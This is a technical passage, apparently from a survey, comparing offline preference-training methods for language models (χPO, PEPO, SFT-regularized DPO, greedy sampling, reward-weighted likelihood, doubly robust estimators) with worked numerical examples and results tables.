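The standard errors are about 1.5 points. χPO works at this scale, and on Mistral it clearly beats the other penalty-based method, but disagreement among several models was a better guide to uncertainty than distance from the reference policy. However, PEPO has a guarantee only for finite tables of prompts and responses, and it produces a combination of models rather than a single model that developers could train further. Another follow-up, *SquareχPO* (2025), builds on χPO to train on preference labels that are corrupted or need privacy protection.

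### Long responses and borrowed data

Reddit summaries are short, but the plain ratio in the χPO link causes problems as responses get longer. If every token of a 1,000-token response becomes 2% more likely, log w is about 20, but w is about 400 million. Clipping keeps such large ratios from ruining the training, but it also makes the pair's gradient vanish early. With R = 1, β = 0.05, and a rejected response whose ratio is still 1, the gradient vanishes once the preferred response's ratio reaches about 37. By then, the probability of each token has risen by an average of 1.8% in a 200-token response, but by less than 0.4% in a 1,000-token one.

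Most logged responses have the opposite problem, a very small weight. In the earlier calculation with independent token ratios, the median weight of a 1,000-token response was 0.007. At that value the linear part of the link contributes 0.007 and the logarithm −5, so χPO is nearly the same as DPO for a typical pair of long responses. The linear term matters only for the few logged responses that have become much more likely. It can affect unseen responses only through how the network generalizes and through the assumption that implicit rewards stay bounded everywhere. An experiment on long answers, with both χPO and DPO tuned over a wide range of β, would be more informative than another experiment on summaries.

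The remaining assumption, that the reference policy wrote the data, fails for UltraFeedback, whose responses come from a pool of other models, including GPT-4. The coverage coefficient that controls the errors compares the new policy with the source of the data, while the penalty in χPO compares it with the reference policy, and the two comparisons can differ completely. Barla and colleagues built a small case with three responses, where the second has an average reward of 1.5 and the others have 1.0. The data source produces the second response 93% of the time, so its reward is well known, but the reference policy gives it a probability of only 0.00025. With β = 0.001 and the true average rewards, χPO's mixed penalty limits that response to a probability of about 12%, and most of the probability stays on an inferior response that the reference policy favors. In their simulation, χPO failed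 on this case, while PEPO found the best response once it had enough data. When the data source served as the reference policy, both methods beat DPO.

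## Pessimism about poorly covered actions

KL and chi-squared penalties depend on how far a policy has moved from the old one. A learner can also lower each action's estimated reward, by more when it has less data on that action, and then choose actions using the lowered estimates. An action that the old policy rarely chose then no longer receives a large penalty once the log contains many records of it.

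### Why the highest estimate is usually too high

Suppose a site logs 1,250 visits, showing item B in 250 of them and each of 100 new items in 10. B has a true click rate of 0.6, and every new item has a true rate of 0.3. Each item's average is an unbiased estimate of its true rate, but the expected value of the highest new average is about 0.68, more than twice the true rate, because it belongs to whichever item was luckiest. In about 80% of such logs, at least one new item has a higher average than B. If the site then shows the item with the highest average to everyone, it gets 0.3 clicks per visit instead of 0.6.

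Decision theorists call this the optimizer's curse. It is worst when data are scarce. If each new item had 1,000 records instead of 10, the highest average would be only about 0.34.

A lower confidence bound corrects for this by subtracting a multiple of the standard error from each average. The standard error of a click rate after N records is at most 0.5/√N. With that value and a multiple of two, B scores about 0.60 − 0.06 = 0.54, while a new item with seven clicks in ten visits scores 0.70 − 0.32 = 0.38. A new item now usually needs nine clicks to beat B, and at least one new item does so in only about 2% of logs.

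Using lower bounds also makes it easier to miss a good item. If one of the new items really had a click rate of 0.9, choosing by plain averages would find it in about 94% of logs, and choosing by lower bounds in only about 70%. A site that could keep experimenting would instead favor uncertain items, because showing them produces data that corrects mistakes, but a fixed log gets no new data.

### Lower confidence bounds in recommenders

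A real recommender can't keep a separate average for every combination of visitor and item, so it needs a model that predicts both a reward and its uncertainty. In a 2021 method that *On the Opportunities and Challenges of Offline Reinforcement Learning for Recommender Systems* (2023) summarizes, Jeunen and Goethals attach Bayesian uncertainty estimates to a reward model. One version uses ridge regression, a linear model that pulls its coefficients toward zero. If z is the list of features describing a visit and an item, the item's score is

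θ̂ · z − α · s · √( zᵀ · (Σ_i z_i · z_iᵀ + λI)⁻¹ · z )

Here θ̂ holds the fitted coefficients, s is the noise in a single reward, λ sets how strongly the coefficients are pulled toward zero, and I is the identity matrix. The sum runs over the log. If each item has only one feature of its own, the square root becomes 1/√(N + λ), which is essentially the counting rule above. With richer features, records of similar items also reduce the uncertainty. The method needs no propensities, so it still works if several logging policies ran at once.

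Jeunen and Goethals compared choosing items by this score with the usual method of choosing them by their most probable reward, in a simulated environment for product recommendation. Choosing by the lower bound earned more reward across a wide range of settings. The benefit was greatest when the logging policy randomized little, the log was short and the catalogue was large, which are common conditions in practice. The predicted reward of the chosen items was also closer to their actual reward. These results come from simulations rather than live tests, and according to the survey, developers have to tune α and may not easily find its best value.

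*Pessimistic Off-Policy Optimization for Learning to Rank* (2022) extends the idea from single recommendations to ranked lists and compares several ways of building the bounds. It also notes that the exact formulas in the Bayesian approach require a prior chosen in advance and often exist only for specific classes of model. This limitation matters more for language models, whose rewards come from large neural networks.

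Capped IPS is already pessimistic in one sense. When rewards are zero or more, the cap lowers the expected estimate most for policies that favor rare actions. But the size of this reduction depends on propensities rather than on the amount of data. A new item in the example has a propensity of 0.008, so with a cap of 10, a policy that always shows it has an expected estimate of at most 0.08, however long the log grows. A confidence bound would eventually approach the item's true click rate. Capping also does not prevent propensity overfitting.

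### Subtracting uncertainty from a preference reward

The same calculation applies to preference pairs with little change. In a linear reward model, a pair provides information only about the difference between its two responses, so the features of the preferred response minus those of the rejected one replace z_i. The labels follow the Bradley-Terry model instead of being numerical rewards, which changes the size of the multiplier but not the form of the square root.

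Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023) analyzed a pessimistic reward estimate of this kind. Barla and colleagues describe the general method, which is to fit a reward function, estimate its uncertainty and then optimize the reward minus the uncertainty. They consider such methods provably robust to over-optimization but rarely applicable, because the usual uncertainty formula is not very informative for modern language models.

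A further difficulty appears in the earlier example with short, medium and long answers, where every pair compares the short answer with the medium one. The table lists rewards relative to the short answer, minus two standard errors.

| Answer | Fitted reward | Lower bound, 1,000 pairs | Lower bound, 100,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Medium | 0.1 | −0.03 | 0.09 |
| Long | 0.2 | −0.05 | 0.17 |

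With 1,000 pairs, pessimism keeps the policy on the short answer. With 100,000 pairs, the policy picks the long one, even though still nobody has judged it. The bound accounts for label noise, assuming reward is linear in length, but not for the possibility that labelers would find the long answer padded. Counting records avoids this problem because the count for the long answer is zero, but counts are useless when nearly every response is new.

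### An SFT term from a worst-case reward

A 2024 method by Liu and colleagues avoids computing an uncertainty for each response. It supposes instead that an adversary picks the reward function, subject to a charge for contradicting the labels. Let L(r) be the average Bradley-Terry loss of a reward function r on the pairs, and let b be a baseline policy. For one prompt, the learner looks for the policy that solves

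max over π, min over r of: L(r) + λ · ( Σ_a π(a|x) · r(x,a) − Σ_a b(a|x) · r(x,a) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref) )

The adversary looks for rewards that lower the policy's score relative to the baseline's. The baseline is needed because the labels determine only differences between rewards. Without it, the adversary could lower the policy's score by subtracting any constant from every reward, without changing the fit to the labels.

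The next step swaps the order, so that the reward function comes first and the policy responds to it. The best response is the familiar KL-regularized solution π_r, and it achieves a value of β · log Z(x). Writing r as β · log(π_r/π_ref) + β · log Z(x) makes the log Z terms cancel, just as they do in DPO, and leaves

min over r of: L(r) − λ · β · Σ_a b(a|x) · log( π_r(a|x) / π_ref(a|x) )

The first term is the DPO loss of π_r. The second is an SFT loss, which is lower when the policy gives high probability to the baseline's responses. If the baseline is the distribution of preferred responses, as Liu and colleagues suggest, the result is DPO plus SFT on those responses.

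Cen and colleagues derived a similar term in 2024 by penalizing reward functions with a high optimal value. According to Barla and colleagues, the guarantee from Cen and colleagues still depends on all-policy coverage. The online method XPO uses nearly the same term with the opposite sign, which makes the method optimistic.

The swap is the weak point. It is valid if the set of reward functions is convex, meaning that the model can represent the average of any two reward functions it can represent. Huang and colleagues showed that the guarantee can fail otherwise, and they illustrated why with an example of four responses. In it, the learner considers only two reward functions, one that assigns a reward of 1 to the rare response a₁ and one that assigns it to the rare response a₂ instead.

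A learner that solved the first problem would mostly choose a₀, which earns 0.5 under either reward function. After the swap, the learner must choose one of the two reward functions. Their optimal policies give a₀ the same probability, so if the data contain neither a₁ nor a₂, both functions fit the labels equally well and have the same SFT term, and the learner may make the same mistake as DPO. If the set also contained the average of the two functions, which values a₀, a₁ and a₂ at 0.5 each, the SFT term would select it, and at β = 0.05 its optimal policy would choose a₀ 98% of the time.

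The set of reward functions that a neural network can represent is generally not convex, so the theorem doesn't cover the models that developers train. The measured benefits are also modest. Adding an SFT term brought no gain over plain DPO in the dialogue tests by Nguyen and colleagues, and it did worse than the other pessimistic methods in the tests by Barla and colleagues. Using the SFT term to counter likelihood displacement doesn't depend on a worst-case argument.

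### Pessimistic Ensemble based Preference Optimization

Another way to estimate uncertainty is to train several models and see where they disagree. Fisch and colleagues (2024) applied this to reward models and found that it reduced over-optimization, but their method needs a separate reward model. Pessimistic Ensemble based Preference Optimization (PEPO), the method of Barla and colleagues, uses an ensemble of DPO-style policies instead. It has four steps:

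1. Split the preference pairs into L separate subsets of equal size.
2. Train one adapter on each subset. An adapter is a small set of extra parameters attached to a frozen model, here about 0.5% to 1.5% of the model's size. The loss is DPO's with a positive number added inside the logistic function, so the model needs a smaller reward difference to explain the same labels.
3. Give each response the lowest probability that any of the L policies assigns to it, after a correction for each prompt.
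4. Rescale these minimums so that they sum to one, and sample from the result.

If a response won k of its N comparisons with another, then in the theory the constant added in step 2 makes the loss fit a win rate of k/(N + 2) instead of k/N, as though the response had lost two more comparisons. For example, three wins in four are treated as three in six. In their language model experiments, Barla and colleagues set the constant to 0.1, found that its value made little difference, and relied on the minimum for most of the pessimism.

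Suppose two policies choose among one well-covered response and two rare ones. The first policy gives them probabilities of 0.50, 0.45 and 0.05, and the second gives 0.50, 0.05 and 0.45. The minimums are 0.50, 0.05 and 0.05, which become 0.83, 0.08 and 0.08 after rescaling. The response the policies agree on gains probability, and the two they disagree on lose it. Taking the minimum of the policies corresponds to taking the minimum of their implicit rewards, so PEPO samples from the policy that RLHF would produce if it used the lowest of those rewards for each response.

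Rescaling requires a sum over all possible responses, which is impractical, but rejection sampling avoids this sum. One of the policies generates a response, and the sampler accepts it with a probability equal to the minimum divided by that policy's probability. If the sampler rejects the response, the policy generates another. In the example, the sampler accepts 60% of attempts. Sampling takes longer the more the policies differ.

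#### What the guarantee covers

PEPO's guarantee needs only single-policy coverage, and the learner doesn't have to know which policy wrote the responses. But it applies to finite tables, where the model learns a separate value for every prompt and response. The bound on PEPO's shortfall is proportional to

√( C · exp(R) · |X| · |A|² / n )

apart from logarithmic factors, where |X| is the number of prompts, |A| the number of responses and R the range of the rewards. With every possible text counted as a response, the bound says nothing useful about a language model.

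The theory also requires more policies than the experiments used. To be pessimistic about every comparison with probability 1 − δ, the number of policies, L, must be at least 3.5 · log(|X| · |A|²/δ). Even one prompt with three responses requires 19 policies at 95% confidence, while Barla and colleagues tried two to four.

#### Tests from 7 to 34 billion parameters

Barla and colleagues trained Zephyr and Mistral models with 7 billion parameters, a Llama model with 8 billion and Yi with 34 billion on UltraFeedback. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model judged the answers against those of the initial model on AlpacaEval 2. DPO's win rate rose for the first few passes over the data and then dropped sharply. PEPO's win rate rose and then leveled off if it used enough policies, three for Llama and two for Zephyr and Mistral. Using more than two made Zephyr and Mistral worse, because each adapter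 then learned from less data. Barla and colleagues report that PEPO also performed well on Yi.

Stopping DPO early doesn't solve the problem, because the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss was not the one with the best win rate.

These results mostly test an approximation, in which the large experiments took the minimum over the policies at each token and rescaled it, rather than sampling whole responses by rejection. Rejection sampling gave the best win rate in a comparison on Llama, but its acceptance rate fell toward zero as training continued. At that point, evaluating it on AlpacaEval's 805 prompts took about 80 hours on one A100 GPU, compared with 1.25 hours for the token-by-token version. All the experiments used a single random seed. Part of the stability may also come from slower training, since with three adapters, each takes only a third as many steps per pass as DPO.

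Disagreement between adapters can miss the same errors as the linear uncertainty formula. If every subset of the pairs favors the longer answer, every adapter may learn to write long answers, and taking the minimum across adapters will not penalize the length. The adapters also share one frozen model, which makes them more likely to generalize alike.

### When plain estimates are enough

Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*, argue that RLHF doesn't need pessimism. Their greedy method fits a reward to the pairs by maximum likelihood, takes it at face value and computes the KL-regularized solution. DPO does the same in one step if its fit is exact. For offline data, with rewards between 0 and 1, they prove that the resulting policy is within ε of the best one with probability 1 − δ if the number of pairs is at least

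(6/β) · exp(2/β + 1) · C_ref · log(N_R/δ) / ε

N_R is the number of reward functions considered, which must include the true one. C_ref measures how well the data cover the reference policy, and equals 1 if the pairs follow that policy exactly. "Best" means best under the KL-regularized objective, which penalizes both the policy and its competitor for moving away from the reference policy.

The proof uses two properties of that objective. First, a KL-regularized solution can't change any response's probability by more than a factor of exp(1/β), so data that cover the reference policy also cover every candidate policy to some degree. Second, the objective is smooth around its maximum, so a small error in the reward lowers the resulting policy's objective value by only about the square of that error. The required number of pairs therefore grows as 1/ε instead of the usual 1/ε².

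The drawback is the exponential factor. With log(N_R/δ) = 100 and C_ref = 1, guaranteeing ε = 0.1 requires about 120,000 pairs at β = 1 and about 80 trillion at β = 0.1.

Ji, Di and colleagues (2026), in *On the Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Multi-Armed Bandits with KL Regularization*, analyze the pessimistic alternative for a log with numerical rewards. Their algorithm, KL-PCB, subtracts from each action's average reward a penalty proportional to 1/√N, where N is that action's number of records. It then applies the RLHF formula to the result, so it joins the recommender's lower confidence bound to the language model's KL penalty. With S contexts, A actions and C now standing for the largest importance weight of the best regularized policy, its shortfall is at most about

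S · A · C / (β · n) when β is above √(S · A · C / n), and √(S · A · C / n) when β is below it

apart from constants and logarithms. They prove that no algorithm can do better in the worst case.

The two papers' bounds aren't directly comparable because their settings differ, but the main factors in them are. In the original three-item example at β = 0.1, C is 13, while exp(1/β) is about 22,000. The pessimistic bound depends on how far the best policy moves, whereas the greedy bound depends on how far any policy could move. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that it is still unknown whether greedy learning needs the full exponential factor.

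#### With or without the KL term

The dispute is partly about how to measure success. Huang and colleagues judge policies by their true reward, while the greedy theorem includes the KL term. The four-response example shows the difference. Suppose again that n = 100, neither unseen response is in the data, and the greedy learner settles on the wrong reward function.

| | β = 1 | β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
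| True reward of the greedy policy | 0.313 | 0.002 |
| True reward of the best regularized policy | 0.319 | 0.998 |
| Greedy shortfall on the KL-regularized objective | 0.006 | 0.995 |

At β = 1, the greedy policy is nearly optimal by the regularized measure, but only because the strong penalty keeps even the best regularized policy close to the reference. Always choosing a₀ would earn 0.5. At β = 0.05, the greedy policy fails by both measures. Including the KL term is therefore enough to make plain estimates work only when the penalty is strong.

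The theorems are consistent with each other. The greedy bound is useful only while exp(2/β) stays below the number of pairs n, so β can't shrink faster than about 1/log n. The true reward lost to the penalty then also shrinks like 1/log n, the slow rate that Huang and colleagues found for DPO in their worst case. With pessimism, β can shrink much faster.

The measure matters more when preferences are cyclic. Huang and colleagues proved that no algorithm can have a single-policy guarantee without the Bradley-Terry assumption, yet Wu and colleagues have a guarantee for general preferences that requires coverage of the reference policy alone. The first result lets the rival policy choose any response, including ones the data hardly cover, while the second applies the KL penalty to the rival too, which keeps it near the data.

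So the choice depends partly on the purpose of the penalty. If developers value closeness to the reference because it keeps text fluent, the measure of success should include the KL term. If they use the penalty only to guard against bad reward estimates, true reward is the right measure, and a greedy guarantee at large β is of little use. At the β values common in preference training, 0.01 to 0.1, the greedy theorem requires impossible amounts of data under either measure.

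Wu and colleagues simulated online learning with six actions at β = 1. Greedy sampling did about as well as optimistic methods, with slightly higher cumulative losses. These experiments don't settle whether pessimism helps offline. A useful test would compare greedy and pessimistic policies trained on the same fixed pairs at β = 0.1 and below.

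## When the logging policy is unknown or differs from the reference

Unlike recommender logs, preference datasets usually lack propensities, and a developer who downloads one often can't recover them. UltraFeedback, used in several of the experiments above, has about 60,000 prompts. Barla and colleagues point out that some of the models that answered them are proprietary, so anyone training a smaller model can't access their probabilities. Even with full access, a developer would have to compute each response's propensity by averaging its probabilities under all the models, weighted by each model's share of the data.

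### What goes wrong

Suppose the reference policy gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05, as before, but a different model wrote the data, with probabilities of 0.01, 0.50 and 0.49. A policy identical to the reference has a KL penalty of zero, but its coverage coefficient, measured against the data, is 49, because it mostly gives A, which is rare in the data. A policy identical to the data source has a coefficient of 1, the best possible, but its KL divergence from the reference is 1.42, so the penalty discourages the policy that the data cover best.

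The ratios π_θ/π_ref are also no longer importance weights. Before training they equal 1 for every response, while the true weights are 70 for A, 0.5 for B and 0.1 for C. Averaging the rewards with ratios of 1 gives 0.746, the expected reward of the data source, instead of the reference's 0.545. For the policy that always gives C, the ratio for C is 20 and the expected estimate is 8.8 instead of 0.9. Self-normalization doesn't fix this in general. For the equal-shares policy, it gives about 0.85 instead of 0.667.

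If labelers follow the Bradley-Terry model and the data cover the responses, DPO finds the right reward differences even when the reference didn't generate the data, because it doesn't use its probability ratios as weights. If either condition fails, the source of the responses affects the result. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) treats the source and the reference as separate inputs to DPO. The optimum generally has no closed form, but setting the gradient to zero shows that each response's predicted win rate against the source's responses must equal its actual win rate.

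The response that DPO favors can depend on how often the source produces each response, even when the labelers' preferences stay the same. Suppose labelers prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, each 80% of the time. If the source produces all three equally often, the fitted rewards are equal and DPO returns the reference policy. If 80% of the responses are B and the rest are split evenly between A and C, the fitted reward drops by 0.93 from A to B and by another 0.93 from B to C, so training favors A. If 80% are C, training favors B.

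### Fitting the logging policy to its own log

London and Sandler extend their method to logs from an unknown policy in two steps:

1. Ignore the rewards and fit a softmax policy that predicts the logged actions, using strong L2 regularization. Call its parameters θ̂₀.
2. Train the new policy on the rewards, with the penalty λ · ‖θ − θ̂₀‖².

At first this looks like cheating, because the prior in their theory must not depend on the data. They avoid the problem by centering the prior on the average of θ̂₀ over all the logs that the old policy could have produced, which doesn't depend on the particular log. Strong regularization keeps any one record from changing the fit much, so θ̂₀ lies close to that average. Their bound then replaces the distance from the logging policy's parameters with

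‖θ − θ̂₀‖ + (L/κ) · √( 2 · ln(4/δ) / n )

where L limits how steeply the fitting loss can change, κ is the strength of the regularization in step 1, and 1 − δ is the confidence level. With their κ of 0.01, 59,000 records and 95% confidence, the second term is about 1.2 · L.

The fitted policy worked almost as well as the true one. These are average rewards over ten logs:

| Method | Fashion-MNIST, true policy | Fashion-MNIST, fitted policy | CIFAR-100, true policy | CIFAR-100, fitted policy |
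|---|---|---|---|---|
| IPS with LPR | 0.796 | 0.795 | 0.555 | 0.546 |
| Weighted log-likelihood with LPR | 0.798 | 0.798 | 0.614 | 0.614 |

This was a favorable test because the logging policy was a softmax policy over the same features. The method also kept the recorded propensities in its importance weights. London and Sandler suggest that fitted propensities may work in the weights too, but they offer no guarantee. Propensity errors matter much more in weights than in penalties. If a fit puts C's propensity at 0.10 instead of 0.05, the IPS estimate for always showing C falls by half, to 0.45, while the same error in a penalty moves the anchor only slightly.

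Language model developers do something similar when they fine-tune a model on the preferred responses and then use it as the reference for DPO. Rafailov and colleagues recommended this for datasets whose original SFT model is unavailable. But this reference fits the distribution of preferred responses, so to estimate the source of the data, a developer would have to fine-tune on the rejected responses as well.

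### Reward-weighted likelihood

In their paper on imitation-regularized learning, Ma and colleagues show that a recommender can also improve on its logging policy without estimating it. They start from the inequality log w ≤ w − 1. If rewards are never negative,

(1/n) · Σ_i r_i · log w_i ≤ (1/n) · Σ_i r_i · (w_i − 1)

The right-hand side is the IPS estimate of the new policy's improvement over the logging policy. On the left, as in the imitation penalty, the propensities only add a term that doesn't depend on π. Maximizing the reward-weighted likelihood, (1/n) · Σ_i r_i · log π(a_i|x_i), therefore maximizes this lower bound without requiring the propensities. They are still needed to compute the bound's value, which is the amount of improvement it guarantees. Ma and colleagues suggest using a fitted logging policy for that calculation, as a heuristic.

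With unlimited data and a flexible model, the solution multiplies each action's probability under the logging policy by its reward, then rescales the products to sum to 1. In the original three-item log, this gives 0.64 for A, 0.28 for B and 0.08 for C. The expected reward rises only from 0.545 to 0.561, because A's weight still includes its frequency in the log. The method can be used without knowing the logging policy, but its result depends heavily on that policy.

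SFT on preferred responses is a special case in which each winner has a reward of 1 and each loser has a reward of 0. A response's average reward is then its win rate against the data source. The inequality implies that the ideal result beats the source at least half the time, though it gives no such guarantee against the model that the developer started with.

In *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization*, Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre (2025) report experiments that fit this reading. They fine-tuned two models on the preferred responses from two datasets. Magpie-Air's responses come from a model stronger than both, while UltraFeedback's are worse than the two models' own. The table shows length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

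| Model and dataset | Before SFT (%) | After SFT on preferred responses (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, Magpie-Air | 18.1 | 23.0 |
| Mistral 7B, Magpie-Air | 27.6 | 25.3 |
| Llama 8B, UltraFeedback | 18.1 | 9.8 |
| Mistral 7B, UltraFeedback | 27.2 | 13.4 |

Mistral's small drop on Magpie-Air is the exception, although its unadjusted win rate and its score from a separate reward model both rose. On UltraFeedback, SFT brought the model closer to the data by lowering the model's quality.

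### A test for unrecorded causes

A fitted logging policy can also show whether the old system used information that the log omits. Ma and colleagues fit a policy π̂ to the logged actions and average log(p_i / π̂(a_i|x_i)) to estimate KL(μ ‖ π̂). If the log contains everything the system used and the fitted model is flexible enough, this estimate should be close to zero. If a variable is missing, the smallest achievable value is the mutual information between that variable and the action, given the recorded context.

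In a well-known medical dataset on kidney stones, doctors mostly operated on large stones and treated small ones with a less invasive puncture.

| | Cured by surgery | Cured by puncture |
|---|---|---|
| Small stones | 93% of 87 | 87% of 270 |
| Large stones | 73% of 263 | 69% of 80 |
| All patients | 78% of 350 | 83% of 350 |

Surgery has a higher success rate than puncture for both small and large kidney stones, but a lower one overall. Suppose the log omits stone size but records the probability of each choice, which for surgery was 24% with small stones and 77% with large ones. Half of all patients had surgery, so the best imitation of the logging policy without stone size chooses surgery 50% of the time. The average log ratio of recorded to imitated probabilities is then 0.14 instead of zero, which shows that a variable is missing. IPS with the recorded probabilities still estimates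 the success rates correctly, at 83% for surgery and 78% for puncture.

Ma and colleagues propose collecting new data with the imitation policy, because its choices can't depend on the hidden variable. In a simulation, the estimate for surgery from an ordinary regression rose from 78.0% to the correct 83.3%, and the IPS estimate became less noisy.

A positive result can also mean that the model is too simple. On a dataset of handwritten digits with no hidden features, a restricted model scored 0.60 and a more flexible one 0.02. On the Criteo log, even the best imitation scored 0.35, and the dataset's creators confirmed that features were missing.

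The test needs recorded propensities, so nobody can apply it to UltraFeedback. The most obvious hidden variable there is which model wrote each response. It may be harmless, because it affects which responses appear but doesn't directly affect the label if the judge sees only the prompt and the text. The kidney-stone problem would arise if the record omitted something that influenced both the response and its label, such as an earlier turn in the conversation.

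### Resampling from the reference model

A developer can make the logging policy known by discarding the dataset's responses and sampling new ones from the reference model, as Ma and colleagues would rerun a recommender with the imitation policy. The new responses need new labels, usually from a reward model.

Matrenok and colleagues compared three sources of pairs, each with and without first running SFT on the preferred responses, which makes six settings. The last column of this table follows from how each setting selects its pairs.

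| Source of each pair | Largest value of π_ref/μ |
|---|---|
| The dataset's own responses | Unknown |
| Two random responses out of six from the starting model | 1 |
| The best and worst of six from the starting model | 5.3 |

When pairs are chosen at random, the logging policy is exactly the reference policy, as the chi-squared guarantee assumes. Pairing the best response with the worst gives a clearer contrast but removes most of the middling responses. A response of median quality has only a 6% chance of being the best or worst of six, compared with a 33% chance of being in a random pair, so it appears 5.3 times less often in the data. The mismatch is never larger than this, so any policy's coverage coefficient can grow by at most that factor.

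Most of the training methods tested did best with the dataset's own responses on Magpie-Air and with fresh responses on UltraFeedback. So knowing the logging policy, which fresh responses make possible, didn't make up for losing a stronger model's answers, but replacing the dataset's answers did little harm when they were poor.

Their own method, QRPO, trains on single scored responses, which the DPO derivation can't handle because log Z(x) doesn't cancel. It replaces a response's reward with its quantile q, the share of the reference model's responses to the same prompt that score no higher. If scores are continuous, q is uniform between 0 and 1 for responses from the reference, so

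Z = ∫₀¹ exp(t/β) dt = β · (exp(1/β) − 1)

for every prompt. QRPO then fits β · log(π_θ/π_ref) to q − β · log Z with a squared loss. The target is defined for any response, whoever wrote it. At β = 0.1, a response gains probability only if it beats about 77% of the reference's responses, and the exact solution never raises a probability more than tenfold.

The best source of responses depended on β. For Llama on Magpie-Air, the model's own responses worked better at β = 0.1, but the dataset's responses gave the best results overall at β = 0.003. Coverage may explain this. At β = 0.003, the ideal policy concentrates on roughly the top 0.3% of the reference's responses. A handful of samples from the reference will rarely include any of these, but a stronger model may often write them. Matrenok and colleagues caution that using such a weak penalty with data the model did not generate would probably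 be unstable in a large training pipeline.

With each method in its best setting, QRPO reached a length-adjusted win rate of 49.8% for Llama on UltraFeedback, compared with 39.4% for DPO. For Mistral on the same data, both reached 38.8%.

### Changing the normalizing policy

Preference losses can also divide by something other than the reference policy. Agarwal, Dann and Marinov (2025), in *Design Considerations in Offline Preference-based RL*, analyze a family of losses built on

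log( π(a_w|x) / m(a_w|x) ) − log( π(a_l|x) / m(a_l|x) )

where m can be any positive function, even one that doesn't sum to 1. DPO and IPO use the reference policy. CPO and SimPO use a constant, and R-DPO multiplies the reference by a factor that depends on length. SLiC exists in both forms. Its early version used raw probabilities, and *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) describes a later one that divides by the reference.

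Under the Bradley-Terry model and the logistic loss, the ideal solution is proportional to m · exp(r/β), regardless of where the data came from. The data source determines how accurately training can find that solution. Agarwal and colleagues assume that the implicit reward's mean squared error on the ideal policy's responses is at most a constant times its mean squared error on the data. A bound on the ratio of the ideal policy's probabilities to the data source's guarantees this, but a weaker condition can suffice. For example, if rewards are linear in some features, the data need to cover only the relevant combinations of features, not every response.

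In the borrowed-data example, the choice of m strongly affects how well the data cover the ideal policy. The table shows coverage coefficients measured against the data source.

| Normalizing policy | β = 0.1 | β = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Reference | 3.9 | 45 |
| Constant | 1.8 | 8.3 |
| Data source | 1.9 | 1.0 |

With the reference as m, a stronger penalty makes coverage worse because it pulls the policy back toward A. This reverses the usual advice to raise β when data are sparse. Using the data source as m would avoid this problem, but its probabilities are unavailable for UltraFeedback, and it would anchor the model to other models' behavior instead of its own skills. Setting m to a constant removes the anchor. In a summarization experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, dropping the reference made results slightly but consistently worse.

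### Which guarantees survive

| Recommender result | When nobody knows the logging policy |
|---|---|
| Unbiased IPS, variance penalties and the average-weight check | Lost, because they need each record's propensity |
| Penalty toward a fitted logging policy | The penalty still works, but its proof needs true propensities in the weights |
| Reward-weighted likelihood | Holds, as an improvement over the data source |
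| Lower confidence bounds on rewards | Hold, if the reward model is right |

Guarantees based on coverage also hold when coverage is measured against the data. *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) proves that its algorithm can compete with any target policy that the data cover. PEPO can do the same for finite tables.

Guarantees that measure distance from the reference policy must assume some relation between that policy and the one that generated the data. χPO's guarantee requires the two to be identical. According to Barla and colleagues, Liu and colleagues' analysis of DPO with an SFT term requires only a baseline policy whose probabilities are never many times larger than those of the policy that generated the data.

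A developer can create such a link by adding the reference model's own responses to the pool. If they make up at least one in K of the responses, then μ is at least π_ref/K everywhere, and

Σ_a π(a|x)² / μ(a|x) ≤ K · Σ_a π(a|x)² / π_ref(a|x)

A chi-squared penalty toward the reference then bounds the coverage coefficient for the data again, though the bound is looser by a factor of K. If a fifth of the pool comes from the reference model and pairs are sampled at random from the whole pool, the coverage coefficient grows at most fivefold, and the bound on reward errors grows by at most a factor of √5, or about 2.2. The new pairs still need labels, but this method doesn't require GPT-4's probabilities.

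## Counterfactual estimators used on language model data

Several groups have run recommender estimators directly on language model data, starting from three standard ones. IPS reweights the logged rewards. The direct method fits a reward model r̂ and averages its predictions over the new policy's actions, much as RLHF does. The doubly robust estimator begins with the direct method and adds an importance-weighted correction for the reward model's errors on the logged actions:

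V_DR(π) = (1/n) · Σ_i [ Σ_a π(a|x_i) · r̂(x_i,a) + (π(a_i|x_i) / p̂_i) · (r_i − r̂(x_i,a_i)) ]

Here p̂_i is the propensity used in the calculation, which may differ from the true propensity. The 2017 reward-model repair for machine translation had a similar structure.

### Why one correct part is enough

The logging policy picks action a with probability μ(a|x), so for a single context the estimate averages

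Σ_a π(a|x) · r̂(x,a) + Σ_a μ(a|x) · (π(a|x) / p̂(a|x)) · (r(x,a) − r̂(x,a))

Subtracting the true value, Σ_a π · r, leaves the bias:

E[V_DR(π)] − V(π) = Σ_a π(a|x) · ( μ(a|x)/p̂(a|x) − 1 ) · ( r(x,a) − r̂(x,a) )

The first bracket is zero if the propensities are right, and the second is zero if the reward model is right, so the estimate is unbiased if either is right. If both are slightly wrong, the bias depends on the product of their errors.

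In the three-item example, suppose the reward model puts C's click rate at 0.7 instead of 0.9. These are the expected estimates for the policy that always shows C:

| Propensity used for C | Direct method | IPS | Doubly robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 (correct) | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.45 | 0.80 |
| 0.01 | 0.70 | 4.50 | 1.70 |

In the last row, the correction makes the estimate worse. For this policy, that happens whenever the assumed propensity is less than half the true one, which is a small error for a language model. If an estimated logging policy makes each token of a 200-token response 2% too unlikely, the first bracket is about 51, and a reward error of 0.01 produces a bias of 0.5.

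The correction also has lower variance than IPS, because it weights the prediction errors instead of the whole rewards. With correct propensities and 1,000 visits, the standard error of the estimate for always showing C falls from 0.13 to 0.05. Even a perfect reward model would only reduce it to 0.04, because the weights still multiply the randomness of individual clicks.

### Evaluating a model with another model's feedback

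In *Off-Policy Evaluation from Logged Human Feedback*, Bhargava, Jain and colleagues (2024) ask whether human rankings of one model's responses can replace a new human study of another model. In their setup, the logging policy draws K of the L possible responses to a prompt, in order and without repeats, and a person reorders the list by preference. A policy's value is the probability that the first response it draws is also the person's favorite in the list.

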